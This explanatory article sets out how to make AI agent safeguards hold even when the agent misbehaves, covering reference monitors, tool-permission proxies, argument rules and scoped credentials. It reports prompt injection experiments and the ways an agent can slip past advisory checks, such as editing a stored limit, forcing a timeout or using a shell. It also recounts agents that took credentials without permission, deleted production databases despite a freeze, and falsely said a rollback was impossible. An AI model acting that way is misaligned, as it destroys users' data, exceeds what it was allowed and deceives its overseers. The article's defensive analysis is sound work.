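# Which AI agent safeguards must survive misbehaviour: data egress, tool permissions, approvals and audit records

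## What separates a control from a check the agent can bypass

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by requesting actions from ordinary software and reading the results. Companies use agents to edit code, search files, answer customers and move money, and they add safeguards, meaning anything that should prevent, limit, detect or record harm. Many of these safeguards work only while the agent cooperates. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that reads customer records, writes emails and issues refunds. The shop can instruct the model not to refund more than 100 euros, or it can set its payment service to refuse larger refunds. Both give the same result as long as the agent follows the instruction. If the agent requests a refund of 900 euros, the instruction has failed, but the payment service still refuses the request.

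### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools. For the shop, these tools look up a record, send an email and issue a refund. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The harness parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, which may be another tool call or a closing message to the customer.

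Every effect on the world therefore passes through software that is separate from the model. The enforcement point is where that software allows or blocks an action before it takes effect. The input side of the loop has no comparable boundary. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, points out that the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the agent's stored memory and the output of its tools all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but a claim of authority in a customer's email is also just tokens, chosen by the customer. The consequences of a bad output depend on the agent's tools. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

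### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The simplest kind of misbehaviour is error. A sponsored post published in 2026 by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, describes an agent in a live system that found an access token, guessed at what it covered and deleted a production database along with its backups. The post is weak evidence because it names neither the company nor the agent, but the failure it describes doesn't require an attacker.

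Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page, email or tool result, and they distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means inducing a model to break its safety policies. For the support agent, the obvious source is a customer's email. Leong tested the effect by placing a forged record with false authority in the agent's memory, beside a genuine record that said to preserve the files. Under a permissive system prompt, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro (all since superseded) called the deletion tool in every one of 150 trials. Two of the three also did so fairly often in the baseline, at 36% and 62%. Across fifty varied wordings and 29 model endpoints, the average was far lower, at 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2% depending on which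 deletion calls are counted. Agents therefore have no single rate of obeying injected text, and a rate that a shop measures applies only to its own prompt and model in the period tested.

An agent can also exceed its permissions to complete a task, even when it has made no mistake and nobody has tricked it. The ISACA post describes a controlled evaluation in which testers denied an agent the credentials its task required. The agent extracted them from its environment without permission and finished the task.

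Concealment is when the agent misreports or hides what it did. A support agent might tell the shop that it has issued a refund when it has not, or delete a line from its own log. Concealment is a separate category because it defeats every safeguard that relies on the agent's account of events.

These are often hard to tell apart from outside, and choosing safeguards often doesn't require it. Anderson (1972) reached the same view in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which reports the work of a panel advising the US Air Force. The panel adopted the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments about motive, since a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk called for the same defence.

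### The definition and three questions

A control is a safeguard that makes some property *P* hold whatever the agent outputs, provided a stated set of trusted parts works as specified. Formally, let *T* be the trusted parts, *o* = (*o*₁, *o*₂, …) any sequence of model outputs, and run(*o*) the events that follow when the harness processes *o*. The safeguard is a control for *P* if, whenever *T* works as specified, *P* is true of run(*o*) for all *o*. The definition does not depend on the agent's intentions or quality. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) likewise bases its design's guarantees on the enforcement layer, not on the model's correctness or alignment.

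Test runs alone cannot establish the "for every" claim. A thousand runs without a violation show only that the agent did not produce a harmful sequence in those runs. Anderson's panel held that even a failed attempt to penetrate a system gave no grounds for certifying it, because an undiscovered route might remain. The argument for a control has to be based on how the parts fit together. Testing can then look for mistakes in how they were built.

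Whether a safeguard counts as a control also depends on which property *P* it is meant to enforce. Leong built an external monitor that admitted only authenticated records to the agent's memory and limited deletions to the files named in a token. Over 1,350 sandbox trials, the monitor rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records, and the agents deleted no file outside a token's scope. They attempted 83 such deletions, 34 of which would have passed a check that looked only at the text of the file path. But when a party with a valid token asked for deletions within its scope, the agent carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor was a control for "no deletion outside the scope", but the system had no control for "no unwanted deletion". Leong calls the trials a test of correct functioning because the checks are deterministic by construction. A separate set of 473 attacks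 found one flaw in the implementation, which has since been patched.

That flaw was in a trusted part, and lists of trusted parts tend to be longer than people expect. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) give an unusually frank list in *Agenra*. Agenra is a language for writing rules about tool calls, with a monitor that checks each call before it runs and is meant to block violations "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". Its core has machine-checked proofs, but they do not cover the Python code that translates the rules and forwards the calls. That code must therefore be trusted, as must the tools (to do only what their declarations state), the content scanners and the human reviewers. The agent may propose calls but may not change the rules or issue approvals, and the boundary that enforces this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Whether a safeguard is a control depends on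 what else the agent can reach. Agenra's monitor is a control for an agent that can only propose calls, but it would become an advisory check if someone gave that agent a tool that runs Python inside the monitor's own process.

Nobody can inspect every possible sequence of outputs, but three questions catch most failures.

A safeguard is a control only if the agent can't keep it from running. If the support agent must itself call a review tool before it sends an email, it can leave out the call. It can also bypass a filter that runs on every call to the email tool if it has another way to send messages. If the harness skips a check that times out, an agent that can write long enough inputs can avoid the check by causing a timeout.

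An agent can bypass a safeguard if it can directly alter the safeguard's code, rules or stored state. People usually remember the code but forget the state. Suppose the harness limits refunds per day but keeps the running total in a notes file that the agent can edit. The agent can defeat the limit by changing the total, even if it can't change the code. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor by an initial state, a function that decides on each requested call and a function that updates the state after each step of the agent, for instance by revoking a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. The agent's actions may routinely trigger these updates, but the agent must have no other way to change the state.

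One test is whether the agent can mislead the safeguard. A classifier that scans outgoing emails for personal data may miss unusual phrasing, even if it runs every time and the agent can't alter it. An employee who approves refunds based on a summary the agent wrote can also be misled.

If the agent can alter a safeguard or stop it from running, the safeguard is only an advisory check, however well it scores in tests. If the agent can only mislead it, the safeguard is a control with an error rate. With such a control, the shop can be sure that an employee approved every large refund before it went out, but not that the employee was right to approve it. Shivakumar and colleagues make the same distinction. Their monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not assess the reviewer's judgement. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to how often a control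 will fail when an agent, or an attacker acting through it, chooses its words to get past the check.

Designers can make it harder for an agent to deceive a monitor by having the monitor ignore the agent's description of its actions. In Agenra, the agent refers to stored values by handles and the monitor looks up the value behind each one, so the agent cannot submit a confidential report while claiming to submit the public summary. Each approval covers one exact call, so if the agent edits the summary afterwards, the old approval no longer applies.

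### The reference monitor

Most of these ideas predate AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and many of those people could write programs for it. Anderson found that the systems on the market gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against a user who set out to break them. His panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test.

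"Always invoked" means the agent can't keep a safeguard from running, and "tamper proof" means it can't alter the safeguard. The trusted parts must also be small, because someone needs grounds for trusting them. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of his day, which ran to more than 100,000 instructions. By that standard, a language model is a very poor trusted part, and a second model that reviews the first is at best a control with an error rate. Anderson has no requirement about deception, probably because his mechanism only looked up whether a given user could read a given file, but safeguards for agents must often judge what an email means.

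Builders of agent systems now cite the three requirements directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between the model and its tool server. The proxy is the only path to the tools, runs in a separate process and applies four layers of deterministic rules, any of which can deny a call. The claim that it is the only path holds only "under the deployment model", because an operator could add a direct connection to the tool server without changing the proxy.

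Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, three years after Anderson, and three of them apply closely to agents. (Levchenko's 2017 slides for *CSE 127*, a university course, reproduce the page.) Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, which makes shortcuts suspect, such as relying on an earlier approval after the permission has changed. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses any access that isn't explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this well, because a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, possibly for years. Least privilege gives each program and user only the authority the job needs, which limits the damage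 from an accident or error. It matters most where a control cannot judge intent. In Leong's 31 trials, for example, the token's permissions limited what could be deleted.

Practitioners have adopted these principles unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of the profession while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". Agents have revived interest in mediation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training body. The guidance states that "the model is never the control" and calls refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern in securing agents.

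### What a monitor cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved some limits that apply even to a perfectly built monitor. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor sees only what has happened so far in a single run, so any rule it can enforce must meet three conditions. Each run can be judged separately, nothing later in a run can repair a breach, and every breach shows up after finitely many steps. Rules of this sort are called safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens.

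Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read yet" state, switches to "file read" when a file is read, and then blocks every send. The shop could use a softer version in which, after reading a customer's record, the agent can send messages only to that customer. Schneider warns that the rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those deep in the system, which is just as true for agents.

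Some guarantees a shop would want fall outside the class. An email leaks a customer's record if it would have read differently had the record been different, so detecting a leak requires comparing runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no email at all after a record has been read, but this also blocks legitimate work. It cannot guarantee that a customer who is owed a refund gets one, because halting the agent does not issue the refund. It also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a maximum waiting time in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more than Schneider's.

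*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that a system does not complete tasks safely just because it blocks unsafe individual actions. *Kairos* (2026) adds that nobody can fully specify in advance what the user intends, a problem Schneider could set aside by assuming the policy was given. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* proposes holding changes in a staging area and validating them before they become final. That helps with a database entry, which the system can discard, but an email can't be recalled once it is sent, so the monitor has to delay or block it. No design enforces a rule that nobody wrote down, as Shivakumar and colleagues say of theirs.

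### Safeguards that may fail

Advisory checks are still useful. A safeguard need not survive misbehaviour if its failure would only reduce quality or waste time, or if a control behind it prevents the serious harm. Instructions to the model are the main example. In a test with new wordings and a system prompt that granted read-only access and prohibited deletion, Leong found deletion calls in 1.76% of 7,500 trials across 15 models. He reports that the failures largely disappear under restrictive prompts, though the comparison with his permissive trials is loose because the wordings changed too. This is a large benefit for a few sentences of text, and it spares users refused calls and reviewers needless requests. But some attacks still succeeded, and Leong's adaptive attacker defeated the prompt-based defences he tested on vulnerable models.

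Self-review, where the model rereads its plan before acting, can catch errors in arithmetic or tone. It is much weaker against injected text, because the reviewing model has read the same text. When Leong told models to analyse the situation first, only 25 of the 509 deletions that went ahead came with any expression of doubt, so a harness that stopped on doubt would have missed the other 484. Checks on format and quality, such as whether an email has a greeting and answers the question, have an even more modest purpose, and a business can tolerate their failures.

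A check that the agent can bypass becomes a problem when it is the only safeguard against an irreversible action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) makes the related point that runtime filters usually cannot make an agent safe if its tools give it too much access, and that some protections belong in the architecture.

### Six safeguards of the support agent

Suppose the shop has put six safeguards around its agent. The harness and the payment service are trusted, and the agent has only the three tools already described and a notes file.

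| Safeguard | Can the agent keep it from running? | Can the agent alter it? | Can the agent mislead it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: no order gets more than 100 euros back | Yes, by disregarding it | No | Does not arise | Advisory check |
| The agent reviews each email before sending | Yes, by leaving the review out | Yes, the review is its own output | Yes | Advisory check |
| Daily refund limit, with the total in the agent's notes file | No, the harness applies it | Yes, by editing the total | Yes, through the total | Advisory check |
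| Payment service caps refunds at 100 euros per order | No | No | No, the service keeps its own totals | Control |
| Classifier scans every outgoing email for personal data | No | No | Yes | Control with an error rate |
| An employee approves each refund above 50 euros | No | No | Yes | Control with an error rate |

The daily limit is the easiest to misjudge, because the harness enforces it and it looks like the cap in the payment service. Moving the daily total to a database that the agent cannot write to would make the limit a control. A cap of 100 euros per call would hold whatever the agent outputs, but it would still let the agent refund the same order ten times, so the payment service also has to track what it has already paid out.

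The two serious risks here are losing money and leaking personal data, and the shop is better protected against the first. Refunds have a hard ceiling, and an employee also reviews the larger ones. Only the classifier stops customer records from going to the wrong recipient, and the agent can mislead it. If the harness sent email only to the address recorded for the current order, and took both the order and the address from the shop's own database, the agent could not email the record to a stranger, whatever it wrote.

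## Limiting which tools an agent may call: a prompt and a proxy compared

The shop's agent has three tools and needs all of them. Larger companies connect one agent to hundreds of tools for payments, code, messaging and user accounts, and then have to keep it from using most of them. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an agent gets a list of tools from a server and then calls them. Microsoft notes, in a post current as of April 2026, that the protocol has no built-in check on whether a particular agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments. Companies that use MCP have to add that check themselves. The easiest way is an allowlist in the prompt, meaning a list of permitted tools with an instruction to use no others.

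### The experiment

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well such a list works. The test registry held 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each tagged by domain (payments, identity, analytics and so on). Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, each tempting an agent with authority in one domain to use a tool from another. Fifty named the forbidden operation outright, fifty implied it, fifty claimed special authority, and fifty began with a harmless request that led to a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the finance chief orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund 5,000 dollars.

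Uppala tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. For each task the model received between 71 and 182 tools. Uppala compared three conditions. In the first, the model received every tool from both domains and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools plus a prompt that listed the permitted ones by name, prohibited all others however the task was framed, and called any breach a security violation. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the list reached the model. A task counted as a violation if the model selected a tool from the forbidden domain, whether or not the tool ran.

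| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The main finding is in the middle column, where the allowlist helped Llama and Haiku a great deal but Qwen rather little. The 95% confidence intervals for Llama (1.8% to 7.7%) and Qwen (30.5% to 43.9%) are far apart. Haiku was weakest against claims of authority, which succeeded in 96% of tasks without guidance and 22% with the list. Qwen was weakest against implied requests, where it violated the allowlist in 58% of tasks. The first column is weak evidence of obedience, since nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. The zeros follow from the setup, because a model that must pick from a list can't pick a tool that isn't on it.

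Uppala required the models to call a tool in every task, which probably inflates these rates because a model couldn't decline. In a further run, the models could decline, and they received 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The tasks were different, but these results suggest that Haiku would break the list less than 11.5% of the time in ordinary use. Uppala also concludes that general capability doesn't predict compliance, but three models and one prompt template are weak evidence for that. The narrower result, that a list in the prompt leaves some violations and that their number depends on the model, agrees with an internal test at Microsoft. In that test, agents with only written safety instructions had a violation rate of 26.67% on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial.

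The proxy added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds, and less than 4.5 milliseconds in 99% of 1,000 requests. Most of the delay came from a database lookup. Uppala measured it on a single machine, and only for the request for the tool list, not the check on each call. Even so, the delay is tiny next to the half second to thirty seconds that a model typically takes to respond. The effect on task success varied by model. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate was 82.1% with the proxy and 77.9% with the prompt, while Qwen's was 48.6% with the proxy and 60.7% with the prompt. Haiku stayed below 20% in every condition. The proxy refused none of the legitimate calls, so Qwen's lower rate with the proxy must come from how it chose among a different set of tools.

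### Hiding tools and checking calls

When the agent asks which tools exist, it presents the proxy with a signed token containing its role. The proxy verifies the signature, looks up in a policy file which domains that role may use, and returns only the tools with a matching tag. When the agent later calls a tool, the proxy checks the tool's tag against the role again before forwarding the call.

The second check, on the calls themselves, enforces the limit, so a company that could build only one of the two should build that one. Hiding a tool makes the model unlikely to name it, but models sometimes invent tool names, and an injected email can supply the name of a real tool. If the server ran any tool named in a call, it would run the hidden one too. Hiding tools is still useful because it gives the model fewer wrong choices and a shorter list to read. Uppala estimates that an allowlist for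 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

Uppala names two trusted parts, the issuer of the role tokens and the tool registry. The proxy's code, its policy file and the network layout that makes the proxy the only route to the tools must also be trusted. Three attacks would still work. A thief with the signing key can issue a token for any role, and someone who controls a tool server can plant instructions in a tool's description. The third attack is delegation, where the agent passes its task to another agent with wider permissions. Suppose the support agent can't close customer accounts but can send requests to an administration agent that can. The proxy then sees a properly authorized call from the administration agent. To stop this, the shop would have to attach the support agent's limits to the request, so that the administration agent can use only the permissions both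 agents hold.

### Rules for arguments

Uppala's proxy treats all calls to a permitted tool alike. If the support agent may issue refunds, it may issue one of 900 euros on an order that nobody complained about. The shop therefore needs conditions on the arguments:

- Allow a refund if the amount is at most 100 euros and the order is the one under discussion.
- Allow an email if the recipient is the address on record for that order.
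- Allow a record lookup if the record belongs to that customer.
- Refuse every other call.

As before, the harness has to get the order from the shop's own database. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy all three conditions for any customer by naming a different order.

Several policy languages can express such rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that pair a tool's name with conditions on its arguments, such as exact values, wildcards or text patterns. If a call matches no rule, the system blocks it and returns an error so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task. The toolkit Microsoft describes accepts rules in YAML, a plain configuration format, or in the authorization languages Rego and Cedar, and evaluates them before each call. It doesn't yet relate one permitted call to another, so the shop would still need the payment service's running total to stop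 repeated refunds. An argument rule also covers only calls that go through the tool, and the credential behind the tool may permit far more.

### What a shell does to the list

A single general tool, such as a shell, can make the list of permitted tools useless. A shell runs any command the agent writes, so the agent may be able to send email, change files and contact the payment service without calling the dedicated tools. The proxy allows all of these actions because each one reaches it as a call to the shell, which is permitted. A tool that runs Python code has the same effect. A support agent can do without either tool, but a coding agent usually can't, so its rules have to cover the commands themselves.

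In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) show with a small example why rules about the text of a command are not enough. An agent may read a confidential inventory file and upload a status report to GitHub, but it must not send the inventory out. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report with the inventory, and uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, so a rule applied to one command at a time must allow both or refuse both.

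A rule could also check the command history, but it would have to match the exact text of the copying command, and a shell offers many ways to copy a file. Separate tools for copying and uploading would help, because each call would then specify its source and destination. The rule would still have to list every chain of copies. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, Sistla and colleagues count *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. Three kinds of action and up to four copies give 120 patterns, none of which covers a chain of five copies. A blanket rule against uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block harmless uploads.

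Tether applies its rules to what a command does. It runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which changes to files go to a disposable layer and outgoing network requests wait at a local proxy. Meanwhile it traces the system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or make a connection. From these it infers events such as "copied the inventory to the report" and "uploaded the report to GitHub". Every file has a sensitivity label, and a copy takes on the label of its source. The rule for uploads is then short:

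allow upload(*file*, *host*) only if label(*file*) ≤ Public

The first upload passes because the report is public. After the copy, the report is labelled Sensitive, so the rule blocks the second upload. It would still block it after any number of intermediate copies. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

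Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding agents, in which some of the agents pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. They ran the same sessions through Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a second language model reviews proposed actions. By default, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the harmful sessions and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's rules as text, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless sessions, fewer than Tether did, but caught only 89.2% of the harmful ones. It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts in either set-up.

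The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes work with databases and background processes, which Tether can block but can't yet check in detail. Sistla and colleagues also refined their rules against traces from the same benchmarks, so the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar work would probably be higher. They estimate that 28.2% of sessions on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a judgement about content. Rules about files and hosts can't catch a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit, for example.

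Tether has many trusted parts, including the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and the code that turns system calls into events. That code had gaps, such as missing some links between files. A model that the researchers instructed to get past the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, though on only ten tasks. Tether is also deliberately cautious in inferring data flows. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, so a harmless search through all files can count as reading a secret and cause Tether to block later actions.

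### Tools that do more than they declare

Even narrow tools with strict argument rules may have hidden effects, because companies often install tools that someone else wrote. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also reports the size of the content to a metrics service. The tool's description mentions only the file write. An agent can follow every rule about tool names and arguments when it calls this tool and still disclose something about a company's private code.

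Inspecting tools before installing them can catch some malicious ones, but it can also reject harmless ones. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants whose descriptions did not reveal the malicious behaviour. From descriptions alone, its rule engine rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the harmless ones, which is no better than chance. With system-call traces and trial runs against mock services, it rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, although it admitted all eight harmless tools only under restrictions. Source-code analysis caught a seventh malicious tool, but the engine then also rejected two harmless tools, including a terminal controller designed to run arbitrary programs. Sixteen tools are too few for stable error rates, but the difficulty is general, because powerful tools look dangerous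 whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

Adam and colleagues let the tool run but limit its effects. Their design first analyses the tool's code to list everything it could do to files and networks. The developer then wraps each such operation in a small sandbox that receives its own policy with every call, and a second analysis confirms that no operation escapes its wrapper. The researchers replayed three scenarios, each in an intended and a harmful version, and the prototype handled all six cases correctly. A conventional sandbox around the entire tool server let two of the three harmful versions through and blocked one intended version. The design puts a heavy burden on tool developers, who must change their code, and on the server, which must prove that it is running the analysed version. Someone must also have already written the policy.

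Tools that are harmless on their own can also do damage in combination. In one of Ravindran and Deochake's cases, a database tool reads customer records and a project-management tool posts them to GitHub. When the researchers removed a hand-coded checker's rules on tool combinations, it still judged all twelve single calls correctly but wrongly allowed four of eight multi-step workflows.

### Who writes the rules

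All these designs depend on rules that somebody has to write, and some of the rules will be wrong. Ravindran and Deochake write that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A mistaken rule gives the same wrong answer every time. Writing the rules can also take a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Their own policy has 24 rules plus lists of paths and hosts, and it took repeated rounds of drafting by a language model.

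This objection has little force for the shop. Its three narrow tools need only a handful of conditions, and because the shop refuses calls by default, forgetting to permit something only blocks legitimate work. The work of writing permissions grows as the tools become more general and the tasks more varied. A personal assistant that books a flight and then reconciles a budget needs different permissions for each task, and nobody will write those by hand.

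Shi and colleagues have a language model write the policies that limit an agent's tool calls. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and proposes updates as the agent gathers information. For each update, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) compares the calls that the old and new policies allow. An update takes effect automatically if it allows no new calls (a narrowing), but needs approval if it allows any (an expansion). In their example, an agent has to post a summary to the user's own Slack account. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the system narrows the messaging rule to that name. If an email containing injected instructions then leads the model to propose a rule for sending mail to a stranger, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

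On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, without a loss of useful work. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. However, Progent guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval. The first policy may already be too broad, and an operator can configure the system to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on similar grounds, noting that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen the rules, and that attacks on the agent's written answers fall outside its scope. The solver prevents the loosening only if the approver recognises a bad request.

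Low attack rates can also hide permissions that are too broad, because a benchmark tries only some of the calls that a policy allows. *Ajar* (2026) measures these permissions directly. If *E* is the set of calls that a task doesn't need, and *h*(*c*) is the harm that call *c* could do, then

leakage = (sum of *h*(*c*) over the calls in *E* that the defence allows) / (sum of *h*(*c*) over all calls in *E*)

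A second score gives the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. Among five defences tested on AgentDojo, two had leakage within 0.009 of each other but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so tight permissions need not make an agent much less useful. Leakage also changed with the model that made the decisions, and even between runs on identical input, which is a good reason to settle the rules before the agent starts work. *ActGov* (2026) describes a process in which a language model drafts rules from tool specifications, records of harmless tasks and successful attacks. A solver then looks for any way the new rules could violate fixed security requirements, and an administrator reviews the rules before they take effect.

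## Credentials behind the tools: the Replit database deletion

Rules on tool calls limit what an agent may request. The effect a permitted call can have in another system depends on the credential behind it, meaning the key, token or account that gives its holder authority there. The shop's refund tool works because the harness presents a key to the payment service. If that key can also change the shop's bank details, an agent that got hold of it could change them without having a tool for that.

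### A freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the live production database. It held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), however, his remark about eleven warnings follows a complaint about invented records.

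The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. It is unclear whether the agent was concealing something or was mistaken. SaaStr calls the claim deceptive but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery. The Stack notes that Replit's public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent said it deleted the database because it had panicked at empty query results, but this explanation is also weak evidence because the model produced it after the fact. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he learned later. Anyone in his position should check the storage service directly for surviving backups.

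Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data. In his post, which NDTV reproduces, he wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, a refund and a postmortem. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta release.

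The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent could delete live data because its workspace was connected to the app's single database, which served both development and production. Once the agent disregarded the freeze, only the connection's permissions could have prevented the deletion, and they allowed it. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. If development and production had used separate databases, the agent would have deleted test data instead of live data.

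Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and gives the published app its own connection to production. The agent can read production data through a read-only copy. Structural changes to the development database reach production when the user publishes and approves them, so a careless approval can still delete a column of live data. The separation also covers only connections that Replit manages. If a user stores another production password among the app's secrets, which the agent can inspect, the agent may again be able to change production data.

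### A token that reached the backups

PocketOS, which sells booking software to car-rental firms, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the database's loss to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) working in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. When a credential there didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production data. To delete it, the agent used a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to the task.

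PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nobody at the company knew the token could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and included the volume's backups, so PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The agent deleted the volume despite written rules against destructive actions, and Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

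Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the token and the deletion but differs on token permissions and backups. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds and says this token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also writes that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, where they can't protect against its deletion. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer. Crane wrote his account roughly thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway couldn't yet tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

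The offsite copies were therefore the safeguard that worked, while the written rules and the token's scope failed. Railway also had a 48-hour period for undoing deletions, but it applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and the agent had used the programming interface (API). In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway's staff had already explained this gap to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

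### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Both agents had ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program has because of where it runs and that apply to every request it makes. The ordinary connection used by Replit's agent already allowed it to delete live data. Cursor's agent could read files across the developer's machine, including one that contained a token.

Ambient authority can cause damage even when a program works as designed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating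 system allowed the write because the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the user and Tymshare and had no way to specify which one it was using.

An agent that reads email can easily become a confused deputy. For example, a customer might ask a shop's agent for the details of someone else's order. The customer has no right to see them, but the harness's database account can read every order. Karp, writing on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, says that a service which uses its own credential for every request needs permission for anything a user might name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will create many such deputies. The Replit and PocketOS deletions don't exactly fit Hardy's confused deputy pattern, because no outsider chose the target and the agent's own mistake caused the deletion.

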